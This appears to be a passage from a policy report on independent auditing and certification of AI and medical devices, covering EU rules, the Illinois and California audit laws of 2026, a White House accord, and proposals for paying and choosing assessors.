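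Manufacturers needed new certificates for devices already on sale. By October 2022 they had submitted 8,120 applications, and certifiers had issued 1,990 certificates. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, because it feared that hospitals would run short of devices. The number of certifiers has since recovered to about 50.

Having too few certifiers creates a bottleneck. If 8,000 devices need certificates and each certifier can assess 100 a year, 80 certifiers would finish in one year, but 20 would take four. A full assessment costs about the same however many devices the manufacturer will sell, so the expense is hardest to justify for products for rare conditions. Manufacturers may withdraw these products even if they are safe.

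A shortage of certifiers favors honesty because a certifier with a two-year queue doesn't need to please any particular manufacturer, and a manufacturer that dislikes a finding can't easily go elsewhere. But the extensions let devices stay on sale for years with certificates issued under the old, weaker system. The EU could have reduced this problem by approving enough certifiers before setting a date for manufacturers to use them.

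### Certificates for AI management

The same firms now certify AI companies against ISO/IEC 42001. In February 2026, SGS certified Bahrain's lower house of parliament and called it the first legislature to hold the certificate. Bureau Veritas announced its Italian accreditation for the standard in July (*ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, 2026). By September, the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had approved four certifiers, according to Lagonsin's *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (2026).

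Sensiba's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* describes two audits. The auditor first reads the applicant's documents, then checks whether staff follow them. The company gets the certificate once it has fixed any major problems, and the auditor returns every year. This schedule resembles UL's, but the return visit covers how the company manages AI and does not test whether the model still behaves as it did. TÜV Rheinland also assessed PIP's management system without testing its implants.

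OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft hold the certificate. CEPA, a think tank, calls it AI's first global trust mark. But some of the large companies have certified only part of their AI operations, so a buyer needs to check whether the certificate covers the product they want.

A company can also buy a certificate from a firm that no accreditation body has checked. BSI has warned of a "wild west" of such providers. BSI has a commercial interest in accreditation, but its concern is reasonable because accredited and unaccredited certificates can look alike to a customer. ISO (2025) has published a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, on the competence and rigour it expects of certifiers, but this helps only if customers insist on accredited certifiers.

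UL has gone further by certifying AI products. In March 2026, UL Solutions (2026) announced the first certificates under UL 3115, its requirements for products that contain AI. They went to an energy management system from Qcells and a building control platform from Omniconn. UL has noted that such products can learn and receive wireless updates after sale. Factory visits can't detect these changes. To keep its usual promise that a product still matches the one it tested, UL would have to test each significant update or sample products already in use.

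### Certifiers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require outside assessment of some high-risk AI systems, including many medical devices that contain AI and some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Developers of most other high-risk systems, including hiring tools, can assess their own systems. A hiring algorithm that needs an independent audit in New York City may therefore not need one in the EU.

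The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and biometrics. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties now begin on 2 August 2028. The EU blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment systems. In July 2026, European standards bodies published the first standard for the Act, which covers how developers organise and document quality control.

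Certifiers need a separate designation for this work. National authorities must check them and notify the Commission and other member states, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Team-NB, which represents medical device certifiers, expected that the process might begin in early 2027, so probably no medical device certifier had been designated under the Act by December 2026.

That would leave less than two years to designate certifiers and assess the devices. Team-NB predicts bottlenecks and a failed start for the Act in medicine. Its members would gain from easier designation, but their warning fits what happened after the 2017 regulation.

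The EU has tried to avoid repeating that experience. A certifier can apply once for designation under both the AI Act and the law covering its usual products. Existing certifiers can also assess AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act, provided that authorities have already checked some of their relevant abilities. They must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028.

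The temporary arrangement may end too soon. According to the regulation's preamble, it lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in late January 2028, about six months before the duties for medical devices begin. The relevant article has no explicit rule on whether a certifier that has applied on time can continue while it waits for a decision. If it can't, a delayed decision could leave manufacturers without a certifier just as they need one.

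Developers will still choose and pay these certifiers. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) notes that scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private bodies under contract to the companies they assess. Government designation can exclude incompetent firms, but TÜV Rheinland was officially authorised when it certified PIP. Authorities will also need to check whether certifiers examine the AI system itself, and whether they ever do so unannounced.

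## Audit laws of 2026, the White House accord and proposals for who pays

Certifiers under the EU AI Act will mostly assess particular products, such as a medical scanner that contains AI, while new American rules apply to the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Illinois passed the first US law requiring these companies to hire independent auditors, and in September 2026 six of them promised the White House they would bring in outside auditors or evaluators. California has focused on who may sell the audits, and Virginia is studying the question.

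### What Illinois requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent third party to audit them every year. The requirement applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A company that qualifies later has 90 days to comply.

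From the same date, each of these developers must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon. The developer writes the framework and sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the framework and assesses its internal controls. A company with a weak framework could therefore get a clean report by following it.

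The enacted text also limits the audit to the Act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and the audit itself. An auditor does not have to check whether the company reported serious incidents within 72 hours or punished a whistleblower. The law firm alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) instead describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act.

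Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer would surely count, but it is less clear whether Accenture's business of building Claude into clients' systems would disqualify it from auditing Anthropic. The Act also allows an auditor to sell consulting to the developer it audits, a practice American law has restricted for company auditors since 2002.

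The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they also make the auditor's work harder to check later, because the auditor may leave without the kind of evidence that inspectors of company audits rely on.

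Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The report must name the people who did the audit and describe their methods and conflicts of interest. The developer must also explain what kind of information it redacted and why, as far as secrecy allows.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold.

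Publicity may do more than the fines to make developers comply. From 2027, large frontier developers must file a yearly disclosure statement, and Illinois will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone will be able to see which companies on the list have not posted an audit. In New York City, by contrast, a missing audit of a hiring tool did not prove that an employer had broken the law.

The Act leaves room for assessor shopping. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the audit duty begins. A trial helps a developer find and fix problems early, but it also shows the developer how strict an auditor is before the required audit, and the Act does not require anyone to publish the trial's result. A developer can also change auditors every year without giving a reason. Illinois could close most of this gap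 by requiring developers to report every auditor they engage.

The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a developer that hires its auditor late in 2028 might not publish its first report until 2029.

### Whether the computing threshold finds the right models

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

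This probably doesn't exempt Anthropic. A company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above the threshold, even if it never releases that model, and "most" doesn't rule out such a model. The count also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so later training can bring a model above the threshold.

However, the framework only has to cover frontier models, which excludes any model below the threshold. Illinois could therefore require Anthropic to buy an audit that leaves out some of its most capable models. Anthropic could include them voluntarily, but a less willing developer could leave them out.

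A developer that never crosses the threshold escapes the audit, and staying below it will become easier as training becomes more efficient. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by three-quarters each year. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations in mid-2026 could then be matched by one trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁵ in January 2028, when the audits begin. The Act would cover the first model but not the second, although both would be equally dangerous.

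Lawmakers chose computing power because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a regulator can check it against records, while there is no agreed measure of dangerous capability. A second test could catch efficient developers, for instance by covering any model that matches an already covered one on standard benchmarks. The state would then have to choose the benchmarks and keep replacing them as models improved.

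### California's two laws and Virginia's study

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about auditors. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates the status of *independent verification organisation* (IVO) for private bodies that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designation and procedures for suspending or removing IVOs that misbehave.

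An IVO can accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The IVO must be operationally independent of the company and can't let the company control its conclusions. Companies don't have to hire an IVO, and the office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme a voluntary framework.

Earlier drafts would have given companies a strong reason to volunteer. In one version tracked by CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described this protection more strongly, as civil immunity. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

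The difference could be worth millions of dollars. Suppose a developer faces a $200 million claim and has a 20% chance of losing. A certificate that cut that chance to 10% would save the developer an expected $20 million. One that cut it only to 19% would save $2 million, which might not cover the audit. Dropping the presumption therefore weakened demand for certification, but it also gave developers less reason to seek out lenient certifiers. Companies had shopped for credit ratings in a similar way, to lift their bonds to investment grade.

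The second law applies to anyone who sells audits, whether or not the state has designated them. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without joining a public registry. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A certificate that a customer asks for, such as AIUC-1, would normally fall outside this definition. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, which testified at hearings on the California bills, overstates the law's scope by describing a ban on all unregistered AI audits.

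California's conflict rules are stricter than those in Illinois. A registered auditor can't assess its own work, including systems it designed or ran for the client. It also can't assign anyone to the audit who had a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bans them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit.

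To register, an auditor tells the agency which standards it applies and which certificates it holds, but the agency doesn't test the auditor's competence. The agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors that break the rules. The audit report must state what the auditor could not examine, but the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the client, so other readers may not see those limits.

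The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its requirements on independence and report contents, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This avoids subjecting the same firm to two sets of rules. It also gives accountants an advantage over specialist AI evaluators, even though professional standards did not prevent the problems with SOC 2 reports.

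The registry could be expensive for small firms. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported that the agency expected an earlier version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If registration fees covered the full cost, 50 auditors would pay $100,000 to $200,000 each, and 500 would pay $10,000 to $20,000 each. The final version may cost less, and the state could cover part of the cost from general funds.

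Virginia has not yet decided whether to adopt such a system. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), or HB 797, directed a legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible and what it would cost. The commission had to consider licensing only if it recommended a framework, and its report was due by 1 November 2026. The Transparency Coalition hopes for a licensing bill in early 2027.

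### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
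2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord had no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force in early December. They have until 31 December to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. No deadline applies to the auditor's work, so a company can keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor.

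The White House published these dates on 3 December, four weeks before the first deadline. OpenAI had already presented its embedded assessors as meeting the accord, and Anthropic has METR as an assessor. Most of the new business should therefore come from Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Four weeks is too short for a careful search, so the schedule favours assessors that these companies already know.

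Avani Desai (2026), chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. This is the accord's main weakness, because two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls and agree with it on a scope that left out the main risks.

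Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from rules requiring accreditation, but Desai is right about the gap. Her remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of assessors' work, and only the first would clearly keep competitors out. She also accepts that auditors and technical evaluators each lack some of the skills the job needs.

The six companies in the accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could decide for themselves what makes an auditor qualified and independent. Because they buy the audits, they would benefit from an easy standard. Trump described the accord as morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. It is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois will accept a federal rule or guidance document in place of its own Act only if that rule or document requires audits that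 are at least substantially equivalent.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more specific terms on outside testing. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the Illinois threshold, so the Code can cover efficient models that the Illinois law would not.

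Signatories promise to have qualified, independent evaluators test such a model, as well as testing it themselves. A signatory can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one it has already assessed and at least as safe. It can also skip the test if it looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and found none. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search.

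The second exception is hard to avoid while evaluators are scarce, but a company that doesn't want an outside test could exploit it by offering a low fee and little access, then reporting that nobody suitable had applied. The EU's AI Office could discourage this by asking to see the offer. After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model to look for risks that earlier tests missed.

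### How many companies have to buy

Very few companies are legally required to buy an audit of a frontier model. The figures below are rough because some developers don't disclose how much computing they use.

| Rule | Who must buy | Approximate number of buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | 5 to 10 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | 0 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | 0 |
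| White House accord | The signatories, by promise only | 6 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models, subject to exceptions | about 10 |

The Illinois estimate starts from the six companies in the accord. All of them pass the revenue test, but some may not have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations. Microsoft, Amazon and one or two Chinese developers might also qualify. Illinois's first list of developers, in 2027, will provide better evidence. Several rules cover the same companies, so the total number of companies is probably below 15.

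Eight compulsory audits a year at, say, $3 million each would bring in $24 million, about a third of what METR raised in commitments in six months of 2026. A market that size could support a few specialist firms, or a small department in each of several large firms.

Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. They suggest that developers consider firms that already audit cyber security, SOC 2 controls or algorithms. A partnership between an accounting firm and a technical evaluator would also cover both skills, but the Act would then have to specify which of them was responsible for a mistake.

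### Why few companies buy voluntarily

The fragmentation that Partnership on AI described is one obstacle. A developer that pays for an audit can't be sure that customers, insurers or regulators will accept it, and may have to pay for another the next year under different criteria. Agreed standards would make each audit more useful to the company that buys it.

Fear of the findings also discourages developers from commissioning audits. Cooley, a law firm, warns that an audit report can show regulators where to look and become evidence in a lawsuit. It therefore advises clients to consider how legal privilege applies to audits, because privilege could keep some of the material out of court.

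Some protection for honest findings would encourage more companies to volunteer for audits. A state could, for example, reduce the penalty for a fault that an auditor found and the company promptly fixed. This would be safer than rewarding a clean report, which would give the company a reason to prefer an auditor who finds nothing.

### Direct payment and pooled funds

Most of the proposals for paying assessors differ in where the money comes from and who chooses the assessor:

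| Arrangement | Where the money comes from | Who chooses the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | The developer | The developer |
| Pooled fund | Developers, donors or a government, through a shared fund | The fund or the developer |
| Clearinghouse | Developers, through a central body | The central body |
| Government testing | Taxes or compulsory fees | A government agency |
| Regulatory market | The developer | The developer, from a list of licensed regulators |

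Illinois and California let companies pay their auditors directly, and the accord doesn't prevent it. Direct payment needs no new institution, which matters when companies have four weeks to hire an auditor. The objection is that auditors still want repeat business, even though both states ban fees that depend on the result.

A pooled fund makes each evaluator less dependent on one company. An evaluator with two clients that pay the same amount loses half its fees if one leaves. If eight developers contribute equally to a fund and one leaves, the fund shrinks by an eighth, and all the evaluators share the loss.

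But a pool achieves little if developers still choose who gets the money, because evaluators would need to please them. A voluntary fund also gives each company a reason to let the others pay. If contributions depend on revenue, the largest companies will supply most of the money and can threaten to withdraw it. A compulsory levy would stop companies from doing either. Illinois already charges large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering its Act, and lawmakers could extend that charge to cover the audits.

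Antitrust law is a further difficulty, because a fund or a shared standard requires rivals to cooperate. The developers in the accord make up most of the evaluators' customers, so if they agreed on a maximum fee, evaluators would have almost nobody else to sell to. They could also put an evaluator out of business by agreeing not to hire it after its report embarrassed one of them. American law generally forbids both kinds of agreement among competitors.

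Independent trustees could reduce the risk by setting fees and awarding contracts, while the companies only contribute. A government can also run the process. SB 813, for example, requires a state agency to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Congress could grant a legal exemption for safety work, but it would need to be narrow, because a broad one might protect an agreement to keep audits cheap and undemanding.

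### A clearinghouse for evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a clearinghouse for AI evaluation. Such a clearinghouse would stand between developers and evaluators. It would collect the money, pick an evaluator with the right skills and no serious conflicts of interest, and pay for the work. The evaluator would no longer need the developer's approval to get its next job. A developer couldn't quietly discard a bad assessment, because the clearinghouse would know about every assessment it had ordered.

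Gujarat's experiment with pollution audits supports assigning auditors, although frontier AI has too few evaluators for random assignment to add much independence. Assignment would still help, because the developer could not punish a critical evaluator by ending its contract. Assignment requires that auditors have a right of access, which Illinois already gives them. A state could keep that right and let a clearinghouse choose the auditor.

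A clearinghouse would also hold a lot of power over evaluators, which could lose most of their income if it stopped sending them work. Developers would have good reason to seek seats on its board. Published rules for assignments would help, as would a ban on developers voting on them.

### Government testing

A government agency can test models itself, using public money. The UK and US institutes already do this, but mostly with the developers' permission. Three proposals in Congress would change that. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois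 audits could continue alongside them.

A public tester doesn't depend on the developer for business, and with legal powers it wouldn't depend on the developer's voluntary cooperation either. But it has to compete with AI companies for staff, and a government that wants a particular company to succeed may pressure the agency. An agency short of staff could hire private evaluators as contractors, and the government would then choose and pay them instead of the developer.

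Secrecy can also make government tests less useful to everyone else, because a customer or insurer who knows neither the rules nor the result of a review learns almost nothing from the fact that it took place. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked the White House to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order from June. There are good reasons to keep some test results secret, such as instructions for making a weapon, but those reasons apply much less to the rules of the review.

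### Competing licensed regulators

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a more ambitious use of competition in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield is a legal scholar. In their scheme, a government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators that show they can achieve them. Every AI company must buy the services of one of these regulators but may choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government can take away the licence of one that fails.

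California's IVOs come from this line of thought. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names the organisation Fathom as the bill's source. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes IVOs as a market-based, outcome-focused approach and calls Hadfield a key architect of regulatory markets. But the final California law doesn't require anyone to buy IVOs' services and sets no outcomes, so it can't show whether the full proposal works.

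The main objection is that companies able to choose their regulator may choose a lenient one, a problem familiar from vehicle inspections and credit ratings. Clark and Hadfield would have the government prevent this by supervising the regulators. That should be easier than supervising AI companies directly, because the government only has to measure results.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) tested the idea with a game-theory model in *Both eyes open*. In the model, companies and regulators copy whichever strategies have had the highest payoffs, and the government chooses how to reward regulators. Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can fail, because companies learn to behave well under strict regulators and badly under lax ones, so the strict regulators earn no bounties.

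Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. An example shows why this works better. Suppose the reward is $100,000, strict checking costs $10,000, and lax checking costs nothing but catches only 20% of unsafe behaviour. Companies behave safely only if the regulator is strict.

| Payment rule | Strict regulator's expected profit | Lax regulator's expected profit |
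|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −$10,000 | $20,000 |
| Payment unless the regulator missed something | $90,000 | $20,000 |

The second row assumes that the government discovers every failure a regulator misses. In this example, strict checking remains the better choice as long as the government discovers more than one in eight of them. But companies may pay more for leniency. If they pay a lax regulator $30,000 extra, strict checking remains the better choice only if the government discovers more than half of the missed failures.

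This would be difficult for frontier AI. A government can count road accidents, but it may not learn that a regulator overlooked a dangerous capability until someone uses it, and some of the worst harms might happen only once. Instead of waiting for accidents, the government would have to recheck some of the regulators' work on saved copies of the models, and it would need its own skilled testers to do so.
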